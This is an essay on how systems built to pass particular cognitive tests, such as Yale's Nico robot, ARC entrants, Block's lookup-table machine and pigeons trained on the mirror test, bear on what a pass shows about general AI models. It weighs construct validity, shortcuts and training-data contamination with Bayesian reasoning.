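# What Systems Built to Pass a Cognitive Test Reveal About General AI Models

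## The tests and the systems built to pass them

Psychologists cannot observe a mental capacity directly, so they set tasks they think only a creature with that capacity can do. Since the 1960s, engineers have built machines to do some of these tasks. When a machine succeeds, some people conclude that it has the capacity, others that machines in general have it or soon will, and others that the task was never a good sign of it. This disagreement has become more pressing because researchers now give many of these tests to large language models, although nobody built the models for that purpose.

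Nico, a humanoid robot at Yale University, is a well-documented case. In August 2012, UPI (2012) reported that Nico could soon recognise itself in a mirror, and that this would count as evidence of self-awareness and an advance toward robots that think for themselves. Phys.org's *Robot NICO learning self awareness using mirrors* (2012) expected this within a couple of months and anticipated "a truly historic moment". *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot*, a conference paper from that summer by Nico's programmers, the doctoral student Justin Hart and his supervisor Brian Scassellati, described a narrower achievement. So far, the robot could use a mirror to work out where its own arm was in space.

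On LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI, someone posted the news under the title *Yale Creates First Self-Aware Robot?* and asked whether Nico's way of passing the mirror test would be cheating. One commenter called Nico "just a robot built to pass a specific test", little different from a machine programmed to announce that it is aware. Another thought that this depended on the method. A robot that identified its reflection by how closely the image's movements matched its own, then detected a change in its appearance, would have a model of itself in a meaningful sense, while one that simply assumed the image was its own would have achieved less. The first commenter apparently conceded that the replies had largely refuted the remark. Someone else pointed out that the mirror test examines behaviour whereas self-awareness is a capacity, so one has to look at how the program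 produced the behaviour before connecting the two.

A capacity here is the underlying ability that a test's designers want to detect, and it should appear in many situations besides the test. A purpose-built system is one that its makers designed, trained or fitted with tools mainly to pass one test or a narrow family of tests. Developers train a general-purpose model on broad data, and people use it for many tasks. The Australian government's page on the *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) gives writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples. Nico is purpose-built and an ordinary chatbot is general-purpose, but many systems fall between these two extremes.

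### Four tests

The mirror test began with the psychologist Gordon Gallup's *Chimpanzees* (1970), which reported that chimpanzees could recognise their own reflections and that monkeys apparently could not. *The Mirror Test*, a later account by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, describes the procedure. Gallup stood a full-length mirror outside each chimpanzee's cage for ten days. At first the animals treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but after a few days they began using it to groom parts of their bodies that they could not otherwise see. To check whether they recognised themselves, Gallup anaesthetised them and put a red, odourless dye on one brow and on the top of the opposite ear. They rarely touched the marks while the mirror was away. Once it was back, they looked at the reflection and guided their fingers to the marks, and some then smelled their fingers. Three species of macaque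 showed no such behaviour, even after three weeks with a mirror.

The test's single item is therefore whether the animal investigates a mark that it can see only in the mirror. Gallup's 1970 paper, as quoted in Nautilus, described the result as "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form". Developmental psychologists soon adapted the procedure for infants by putting rouge on their noses. Some children pass at around 18 months, and most do by age two. Gallup and colleagues stress that the mark confirmed what the chimpanzees had already been doing with mirrors of their own accord, a background that a robot programmed for the test lacks.

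Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, tested whether autistic children can attribute beliefs to other people and use those beliefs to predict what the people will do, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The test, now usually known as the Sally-Anne test, adapts a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally, a doll, puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and has a false belief about where the marble is. A child who answers from his or her own knowledge picks the box. Two further questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at the start, check that the child followed the story. Sixteen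 of the 20 autistic children got the question about Sally wrong. About 85% of the comparison children, a group with Down's syndrome and a group without any diagnosis, got it right.

Neither Gallup nor Baron-Cohen's group had to consider whether someone had built their subjects to pass the test. The designers of the other two tests wrote them for machines and expected engineers to look for tricks.

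In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) thought this rewarded evasion and proposed an alternative in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In their first example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it's too big, and the question is what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer is the suitcase. Any adult native speaker finds this obvious because they know something about objects and containers that the sentence doesn't state. The test was meant to detect whether a computer uses such background knowledge, and Levesque and colleagues were content to call that use thinking.

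The changed word is meant to block shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answers without using the capacity the test is meant to measure. Word order cannot help a program because it is the same in both sentences, and statistics about which words occur together should not help much if the two alternative words appear in similar contexts. Levesque and colleagues also described a flawed item, in which some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can answer both versions correctly while ignoring the rest of the sentence.

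The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of visual puzzles for humans and machines. François Chollet, who created it, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He considered skill at any one task a poor guide to intelligence, since developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Each ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair made up of an input and its output. The solver has to infer the rule and construct the output for a new input, cell by cell. In a very easy example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, the grids are two cells by two. Every input has one coloured cell and three empty ones, and in every output that colour fills the whole grid. The new input has one cell of a colour absent from the examples, and the solver must fill the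 grid with it. Grids in the real puzzles can be up to 30 cells a side. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires no language or schooling, only elementary notions such as objects and simple geometry. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare their systems for them.

### From hand-written program to general model

Entrants to the ARC competitions cover much of the range between purpose-built and general systems. The winner of the 2020 contest was at the purpose-built end. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that it solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. The program searched through combinations of basic operations that people had written by hand, so any information about grids in such a program comes from its programmers.

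A neural network that learns one task is a step closer to a general model. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts over many examples until the outputs are correct. Levesque and colleagues imagined a network that had learned, from an enormous database of distorted digits, to read the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. They wrote that it might do as well as people, but that the task might still be too limited to support a general conclusion.

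Fine-tuning takes an existing model, often a broadly trained language model, and trains it further on a narrower set of examples. According to ARC Prize's guide, language models of GPT-4's generation scored below 5% on ARC when contestants only prompted them, and about 10% after fine-tuning on millions of artificial puzzles. One entrant, Jack Cole, reached 34% by also fine-tuning the model afresh on the worked examples inside each test puzzle. The winners of the 2025 contest, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, combined artificial puzzles with this kind of per-puzzle training and scored 24% on a harder edition of ARC, using a model of only four billion parameters.

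A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but its author can tailor it to a test. The ARC Prize Foundation examined the effect of such tailoring on ARC-AGI-3, an edition made up of small games that come without instructions. Researchers designed harnesses around three of the public games, and the Foundation then ran the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without one. Much of the 97.1% score is evidently due to the harness author's work. For its official leaderboard, the Foundation therefore excludes harnesses and gives every model the same few sentences of instruction.

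Even without a harness, a model may be less general than it looks. The Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some ARC puzzles as arrays of numbers, without mentioning ARC or explaining which colour each number stood for. The model still used the correct colours in its written reasoning, and the Foundation inferred that its training data had included a lot of ARC material. So a model's place on the scale depends partly on what is in its training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

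The practical way to tell the ends of the scale apart is to look for transfer, meaning success on tasks that differ from those a system was prepared for. Chollet distinguishes degrees of transfer. A classifier shows local generalisation if it can sort new photographs of cats and dogs after seeing many others. A household robot would show broad generalisation if it could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 Chollet credited only living things with it.

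Chollet also asks whether the task was new to the developer. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Evans had worked out how to solve such puzzles and coded the solution, so on Chollet's account it was Evans who solved the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* likewise says that when a system contains enough task-specific knowledge, its score measures "the developer's cleverness".

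### What people conclude from a pass

Suppose Nico had gone on to find a mark on its own face. The boldest conclusion would have been the attribution claim, which is that the system that passed has the capacity being tested. In this case, Nico would be self-aware. That claim needs some evidence from outside the test, since a capacity should also be observable elsewhere. The feasibility claim is far more modest: some machine can do what the test requires. One genuine pass is enough to establish this, however narrow the machine. The forecast claim is that general-purpose models have the capacity or soon will. Anyone who makes it has to explain how the machine that passed resembles models that nobody prepared for the test.

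A pass can also count against the test. In earlier work, Scassellati had programmed Nico to classify a reflection as its own if the arm in the mirror moved when Nico's arm did. He said in Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot* that this took a "dumb simple algorithm" and that "maybe we shouldn't be thinking of this as a high-level, complex thing". On that reading, the robot reveals a problem with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity it claims to measure. But Scassellati also warned that children may not use the method that works on a robot. A machine passing with a simple algorithm therefore doesn't settle what a pass means for a child or a chimpanzee.

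Press coverage of Nico mixed these conclusions. Vice reported that, according to its makers, Nico "knows who he is", an attribution claim about a robot that had yet to take the test. The writer then predicted that Nico would soon pass and become the world's first self-aware robot, and that robots in general might come to repair and even replicate themselves. The method described in the article, an image-processing program that spots differences in the robot's field of view, could support the feasibility claim at most. Towards the end, the writer granted that Nico might seem "just designed to game the mirror test", which is the suspicion that the test is weak, but immediately dropped the point for a joke about multiplying machines.

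BBC News' *Robot learns to recognise itself in mirror* moved within two sentences from saying that Nico "could soon" pass the mirror test to discussing self-awareness and "thinking robots". Yet in the same article, Hart spoke of "a spatial reasoning task" and said that the work was "not the endgame of artificial intelligence". Science Illustrated reported that Nico had already passed. Nanowerk's *Using robots to study self-awareness* (2012) was more careful. It said that no robot had yet passed the test, and it quoted Hart describing Nico's use of the mirror as something "required in order to pass" it. The bluntest correction was io9's *No, we didn’t just create a self-aware robot*, which pointed out that Nico had found the position of its arm but had neither passed the mirror test nor identified itself.

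## What follows from a pass: the arguments

Much of the press coverage of Nico took for granted that passing the mirror test would show self-awareness. How much a pass shows depends on how often systems without the capacity pass too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | capacity) / P(pass | no capacity)

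The odds are the probability that a system has the capacity divided by the probability that it lacks it. The prior odds are an observer's odds before the test, and the posterior odds are those after a pass. P(pass | capacity) is the probability that a system with the capacity would pass, and P(pass | no capacity) is the probability that a system without it would pass. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

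Suppose nobody prepared a system for the test, and an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it has the capacity. The prior odds are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The observer expects a system with the capacity to pass 90% of the time and one without it to pass 10% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by nine, to 2.25, which raises the probability to about 69%.

Now suppose engineers optimised the system for the test. With the capacity, it would pass slightly more often, perhaps 95% of the time. Without the capacity, it would still pass 80% of the time, because the engineers would have kept working until it did. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.19, raising the probability from 0.2 to about 0.23. Passing is therefore almost no evidence of the capacity in this system, though it is strong evidence in one that wasn't optimised for the test. A commenter in *Yale Creates First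 Self-Aware Robot?* suggested something similar about the mirror test, which is informative about animals because passing goes along with intelligence in them. This is probably not true of arbitrary robots.

A purpose-built system can also change what an observer should think of a general-purpose model. Suppose a general model passes a test without preparation, and the observer then puts the probability that it has the capacity at 0.69. Engineers later pass the same test with a simple program, whose code reveals a shortcut that the general model might also have learned. The observer raises the probability that a model without the capacity would pass from 0.1 to 0.3. The pass now multiplies the prior odds by three instead of nine, so the probability that the general model has the capacity falls to about 0.43, even though the model hasn't changed.

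The engineers' success might also raise the prior, if the observer had doubted that any machine could do the task. But the prior would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.43 to bring the probability back to 0.69. A narrow success therefore helps the forecast claim only if it is stronger evidence of what machines can do than of the test's weakness.

Bayes' rule doesn't supply the numbers. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about them for decades, mostly without writing them down.

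### A machine with every answer stored

The best-known argument that a system could pass without the capacity being tested comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against the view that intelligence, in the sense of thought or reason, is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He noted that people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In principle, a huge team could write down every conversation in which one party's contributions make sense, and a simple machine could store the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search after every new sentence.

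This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it has the capacity in question. But it only looks things up, and Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on whether they are sensible.

One objection is that this would make every machine unintelligent, since people design them all. Block replied that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would be using its own intelligence, whoever had built it. But if the stored-answer machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers must have thought of it first. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The quality of those games is no evidence that the man is a brilliant player. Block was willing to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently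 from ours. He ruled out only processing as elementary as a search through a list.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputed the inference that a machine isn't intelligent because it looks things up. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could, in principle, convert it into a giant table that gave the same replies. Anyone who credited the model with thoughts would then need a reason to deny them to the table. McDermott thinks people dismiss the machine because they look at the trivial search program and ignore the table, which might contain everything the model worked out. Block had partly anticipated this argument. He held that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as simple.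 They disagree about whether the work that went into the table counts as the machine's own, and neither has an experiment that could settle it.

The objection that matters most for testing is the size of the lookup table. Block considered an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott, using different assumptions, put the table at about 10<sup>17,500</sup> entries. Block answered that his machine only had to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, but not to show that a pass is poor evidence. Mitchell Porter made this point in a mailing-list post, *Re: PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table* (1997), by comparing the Turing test to a thermometer. Heat is not the same as a tendency to make mercury expand, and other things can make mercury rise, but a rising thermometer is still good evidence that a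 liquid is hot.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, developed a rigorous version of this reply. He granted that Block's machine is conceivable and that a pass therefore cannot logically prove intelligence. But he argued that, under very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a pass can still give a statistical proof that the machine has a general capacity for sensible conversation and isn't merely reciting. He concluded only that Block's argument fails to show that the Turing test is insufficient for intelligence, not that the test is sufficient.

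Shieber later calculated how long a memorising machine could keep up a conversation. Each additional bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of conversations the machine has to store. If a conversation carries β bits a second and the store holds *N* bits, the machine runs out of stored replies after about log<sub>2</sub>(*N*)/β seconds. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) takes β to be about 16.7, based on a speaking rate of 200 words a minute and five bits a word. A store as big as the universe, at a density Shieber called a gross overestimate, would last about 37 seconds. A universe ten times older would add less than a second. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density would last less than six seconds.

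So nobody is going to get through an hour-long conversation on memorised replies. But Shieber's result depends on the enormous number of things an interrogator might say, and many psychological tests are far less varied. The standard Sally-Anne story comes with three questions, and a table with three entries can answer them. For a short test with known items, someone could build Block's machine in an afternoon. The practical defence is to use many items that the developer hasn't seen.

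McDermott also warned against a looser conclusion that people draw from Block, that clever programmers can always fake intelligence with a few tricks. Block's argument is about an exhaustive table and provides no evidence that a few tricks would be enough. Anyone who says that a particular test has a shortcut ought to produce it, which is one of the more useful things that builders of purpose-built systems do.

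### Skill that the developer paid for

Memorisation is an extreme way to pass a test without the capacity it is meant to measure. More commonly, a developer "buys" skill with built-in knowledge or training data, which worried Chollet when he designed ARC. He imagined a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with the right action, and handles a new situation by using the action for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game without becoming any better at generalising.

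His definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills therefore accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differed from that experience. If two systems reach the same score, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and practice is more intelligent. He concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X itself consists of learning many new skills.

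Chollet's main example was chess. In 1973 Allen Newell listed the abilities that psychologists had found in human chess players, including planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a chess program would need them too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without most of these abilities, and Chollet says its makers learned little about human thought. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have used a general ability to learn, but we can't infer the same of a machine that got its skill another way.

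Systems trained on data can have the same problem. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Several objections to Chollet have some force. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet's definition also concerns general intelligence, whereas the mirror and Sally-Anne tests concern particular capacities. A person who needs years of lessons to learn to read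 can still read, and a system might likewise learn to track other people's beliefs through a wasteful amount of training. Chollet's argument shows that the system's score would be weak evidence of this ability, but doesn't rule the ability out.

His 2019 description of deep learning is also dated. He compared the neural networks of the time to the program that looks up the most similar situation, but allowed that later methods might generalise better. Today's general-purpose models handle many tasks that nobody specifically prepared them for.

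The connection between general and specific skill can now be tested experimentally. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes models trained on chess, web text and a notation for molecules, with the training signal for one skill withheld. In chess, the skill concerned king safety, and the models did not reach the target level without that signal. When the researchers restored it, models that had reached a certain level of general prediction needed 24% to 38% as much data to learn the skill as models starting from scratch. This fits Chollet's view that general ability makes specific skills easier to acquire. It also means that a general model that passes a test after a little fine-tuning may deserve more credit than a small network that needs a lot of training to pass, because the general model has learned more efficiently.

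### Names and first steps

A test's name can make a pass seem more impressive than it is. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. Researchers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" have assumed what they need to show. McDermott recommended calling it "G0034" and then seeing whether they could persuade anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

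In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, noted that machines had outscored people on a benchmark called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and that headlines then announced that machines understood language better than humans. The benchmark tested only a very limited version of that ability, and many such benchmarks allowed shortcuts. In terms of Bayes' rule, an impressive name leads people to treat a pass as stronger evidence without changing the actual pass rates.

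Researchers could answer that these names are shorthand and that they know what their programs do. Mitchell thought the shorthand misled the public anyway and could unconsciously affect experts. A better answer is that renaming is neutral, since calling a program G0034 doesn't show that it fails to understand. McDermott himself accepted that a program could come to deserve its name. His advice is most useful as an exercise in which the reader describes the pass without naming the capacity and checks how much of the conclusion still follows. For example, "the robot found a mark on its surface by comparing two images" sounds much less like self-awareness than "the robot recognised itself".

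Mitchell's paper also discusses the forecast claim. People often call a success at one task a first step towards general AI. This assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum and that any success moves the field along it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the problem of common sense kept interrupting the supposed continuum.

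The comparison holds only if we already know that the method can't be extended. Some first steps do lead to further progress, and Mitchell's own examples had different outcomes. She listed Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, all of which someone had described as a step towards something bigger. According to Chollet, Deep Blue's methods were of no use beyond similar board games. GPT-3, however, was an early member of the family of models that people now use for writing, programming and research. It had learned from broad data, and developers could extend the same approach. The charge of fallacy is therefore strongest against forecasts based on purpose-built systems, whose success came from work specific to the test.

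### Performance and competence

So far the arguments have been about P(pass | no capacity). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, by the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), is mainly about P(pass | capacity), the chance that a system with the capacity passes. The paper distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). Critics of benchmarks had long said that two systems may give the same answers for different reasons. Firestone added that a system may have the relevant knowledge and still fail because something else gets in the way.

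Babies can know more than their actions show. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare for longer when psychologists show them an object that appears to float without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall. A machine's errors can similarly hide what it can do. Image-recognition networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These answers seem less absurd given that the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same restriction, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

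Firestone proposed three ways to make such comparisons fair. Researchers can give machines human limitations, for example by simulating a retina. They can put people under machine-like restrictions, as in the crossword experiment. Or they can choose a different task for each, as an experimenter rewards a rat with water and an adult with money.

This changes how strongly a failure counts against the capacity. With the original numbers, where a system with the capacity passes 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the system has it from 0.2 to about 0.03. If the test suits the system so badly that it would pass only 40% of the time even with the capacity, a failure lowers the probability only to about 0.14. People who demand strong proof before crediting a machine that passes should be just as careful before concluding that a machine that fails lacks the capacity.

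A defender could always blame a failure on some outside constraint, so Firestone proposed removing the constraint and testing again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case for a real difference between chimpanzees and humans. Firestone drew the same conclusion from a study of nine image-recognition networks. They learned many visual relations but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a failure that neither poor eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain.

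### What a narrow success can establish

Purpose-built systems are still decisive evidence against one kind of claim, that no machine can do a particular task. A single machine that does the task disproves the claim, however the machine works and however much help it had. Psychologists refuted a claim about animals in the same way when they trained pigeons to pass the mirror test.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. One of Papert's examples was Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Deep Blue later showed that a machine could play chess at the highest level, so the system that Mitchell and Chollet use as a warning against optimism is also a good warning against pessimism. It did not show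 that machines can think as chess players do. A sceptic can still argue that they can't, but should admit to having given up the claim that they can't play great chess.

A narrow mechanism may also be a real part of the capacity. Chollet describes an influential view that the human mind is largely a collection of special-purpose mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. He thinks this is probably wrong as a complete account, but if it is even partly right, a program that does only one thing may still do it the way we do. A robot that matches the movements in a mirror to its own could have reproduced one ingredient of self-recognition while lacking all the others. To support this claim, its builders would need more than a pass. They would need evidence about people or animals, for instance that they make the same mistakes as the robot when a delay disrupts the match.

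Critics also risk asking for something that no evidence could provide. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) points out that the only way to know for certain that another body has a mind is to be that body, and that in practice we all judge by what others can do. A critic who rejects every behavioural test of a machine holds it to a standard that no human has met. A version of this complaint applies to Block, who said that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but conceded that he couldn't say much about what that richness was.

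Critics can also set the human standard too high. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of human competence. The writer Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, complained that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, critics would say it wasn't thinking.

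Chollet replied to McCorduck that the critics had often been right, because onlookers had credited the program with the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. This reply is fair only if the critic can say what would count as the program's own intelligence. Chollet's criterion was learning new tasks efficiently, without further help from the program's makers. Demanding more than a pass is reasonable when the critic describes the further evidence and commits to accepting it. Otherwise the critic has simply stipulated that P(pass | no capacity) equals P(pass | capacity), and no result could change the odds.

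### From a weak test to a particular model

A system built to pass a cognitive test can prove that passing doesn't require the capacity being tested. People often conclude from this that a particular general model passed without the capacity. But that is a separate claim about the model's history and workings, and the purpose-built system may not resemble the model at all.

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it gave a stock reply about fathers, because "father" ranked above "everybody" on its list. Block considered it totally without intelligence, yet it was good at fooling people in short conversations. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Its success showed that a short chat with an unsuspecting person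 is a poor test of understanding. It is not direct evidence of how a modern language model produces its replies, since the model doesn't use Weizenbaum's list. Whether ELIZA should lower anyone's opinion of the model depends on whether the model could have learned a comparable trick.

The general model could often have used a shortcut too. Mitchell's later essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists ways a benchmark can overstate a model's abilities. The model's training data may have contained the test questions. Even if it didn't, the model may be able to piece together an answer from similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. In either case, the model has had something like test preparation, though nobody intended it. This is why the earlier calculation raised the general model's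 false-pass rate to 0.3, but not to 0.8, the rate for a system that engineers had optimised for the test. The right figure could be anywhere in between, or no higher than the original 0.1 if the shortcut depends on hand-written code or special sensors that the model lacks.

The best way to find out is to write new items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model with the capacity passes these items 90% of the time and one without it passes 10% of the time. For the general model whose probability of having the capacity had dropped to 0.43, a pass would then raise that probability to about 0.87, and a failure would lower it to about 0.08. This assumes that the results on the old and new items are independent once we know whether the model has the capacity. If another undiscovered shortcut works on both sets, the second pass should raise the probability by less than this.

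## Pigeons and monkeys trained to pass the mirror test

For about ten years after Gallup published the mirror test, only great apes and children passed it. In 1981, Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner, three psychologists at Harvard, reported in *Science* that they had trained pigeons to pass it. Skinner was a leading behaviourist who explained what animals and people do by their history of reward and punishment, and he thought that talk of inner mental states explained nothing. The group ran the experiment in response to Gallup's claim that chimpanzees have a self-concept.

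Gallup took some care to rule out other explanations. Epstein and Koerner (1986) give the numbers in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*. Four young chimpanzees spent 80 hours with a mirror before Gallup marked them. In the next half hour, without the mirror, he saw only one response directed at a mark. In the half hour after he put the mirror back, each animal made between four and ten. Two other chimpanzees, which had never seen a mirror, went through the same anaesthetic and marking and made none, so the dye alone didn't make them touch the marks. The monkeys that failed had spent more time with a mirror than the chimpanzees, at least 168 hours each. Gallup and colleagues also describe a later control in which monkeys that ignored marks on their faces responded to marks on the wrist or belly, which they could see directly.

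In 1994 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the chimpanzees touched their faces more in the second half hour only because the anaesthetic was wearing off. An animal that was merely waking up would touch both sides of its face, but when Daniel Povinelli's group checked in 1997, chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear almost exclusively, and mostly just after the mirror appeared.

### How the pigeons learned

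Epstein, Lanza and Skinner thought passing the mirror test required touching spots on one's own body and using a mirror to find things. They taught three pigeons these skills separately over ten days.

The trainers taught the first skill without a mirror. They stuck blue dots, one at a time, on parts of each pigeon's body that it could see, and gave it food for pecking the dots. Pigeons don't normally peck themselves, but these birds learned to scan their bodies for a dot and peck it.

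For the second skill, the trainers added a mirror and put the dots on the walls and floor of the chamber. At first the bird got food for pecking a dot it could see. Then the trainers flashed the dot briefly, and the bird had to peck the place where it had been. Finally they flashed it only while the bird was facing the mirror, so the bird had to see the reflection, turn round and peck the right spot. No bird needed more than 15 hours of mirror training. The birds never saw a dot on their own bodies in the mirror during this training.

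For the test, the trainers stuck a dot on the bird's breast and put a white bib round its neck. The dot was just visible in the mirror below the bib when the bird stood upright, but the bib covered it when the bird lowered its head to look. None of the three birds pecked at the dot during three minutes with the mirror covered. Once the trainers uncovered it, each bird approached and within seconds began bobbing and pecking towards the part of the bib that hid the dot. Three observers, scoring videotapes independently, counted 29 such responses in three minutes, although the birds got no food for them. One bird also took the test with a bib but no dot, and made no such movements. Epstein (1981) reports in *On Pigeons and People* that the last bird tested kept pecking for more than six minutes.

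Epstein and Koerner noted that the pigeons responded at more than ten times the rate of Gallup's chimpanzees. The difference is less impressive given the pigeons' training, in which food came after an unpredictable number of pecks. Animals rewarded this way tend to keep responding for a long time after the food stops. Chimpanzees lose interest in the marks soon after finding them harmless, as one would expect if they were only curious.

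### What the two sides concluded

The 1981 paper warned that "we should not attribute this, however, to a pigeon's 'self-awareness'" (quoted in Nautilus' *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?*, 2014). Some readers would infer that the mirror test is a bad test. Epstein went further and suggested that "self-concept" is a bad scientific category, because it distracts researchers from looking for the experiences that produce the behaviour. Epstein and Koerner compared explaining behaviour by a self-concept to explaining a liquid's slow flow by calling it viscous, which only describes the flow again.

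That comparison is unfair because Gallup expected a self-concept to show up in behaviour other than touching marks, such as grooming with a mirror, so the idea makes predictions. The behaviourists' own account also makes predictions, which is its main strength. If passing depends on the two skills, other animals that learn both should pass, and a chimpanzee or child who lacks either should fail. Epstein and Koerner accepted that a pass by such a chimpanzee or child would count against their account.

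Gallup and colleagues replied that the training was like teaching people the answers to an IQ test, and that the result showed more about the researchers' achievements than about any ability of the pigeons. They added that if the pigeons' behaviour were equivalent to the chimpanzees', the birds should also have used the mirror to preen themselves, but they did not.

The IQ comparison is partly unfair because the trainers had taught the birds to peck dots on their bodies, but never to find them there with a mirror. The birds had to combine what they had learned about dots on their bodies with what they had learned about mirrors. After watching a film of the experiment, Gallup suspected that the bird was searching for a dot behind the mirror. None of the birds turned round, and Epstein (1985) replied in *On the Columban simulations* that a bird that was merely searching would have done so,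 because almost every dot the birds had seen in a mirror had been behind them.

The preening objection is harder to answer, though figures for untrained pigeons at least fit Gallup's view. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021) watched eight pigeons feeding beside a mirror, a plain wall or a transparent panel with a strange pigeon behind it. The birds preened 249 times beside the mirror and 246 times beside the wall, so the mirror made practically no difference. They did behave differently towards the reflection than towards the stranger. Wittek and colleagues suggest that self-recognition has at least two parts, noticing that an image moves in time with oneself and concluding that it is oneself, and that pigeons do only the first.

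### Trying to repeat the result

For a long time it was unclear whether anyone else could train pigeons to pass. In 1982 Roger Thompson and two colleagues reported that they had struggled to train two birds and had given up on one after nearly a year. Epstein blamed their methods, since one of his birds had become proficient after 59 minutes. Gallup replied that Thompson had since failed again, despite numerous telephone conversations with Epstein about the procedure. Gallup and colleagues later cited a 1994 paper by Thompson and Contie as evidence that the finding was difficult, if not impossible, to replicate. However, Carl Cheney of Utah State University reported in an unpublished manuscript that all four of his pigeons had passed.

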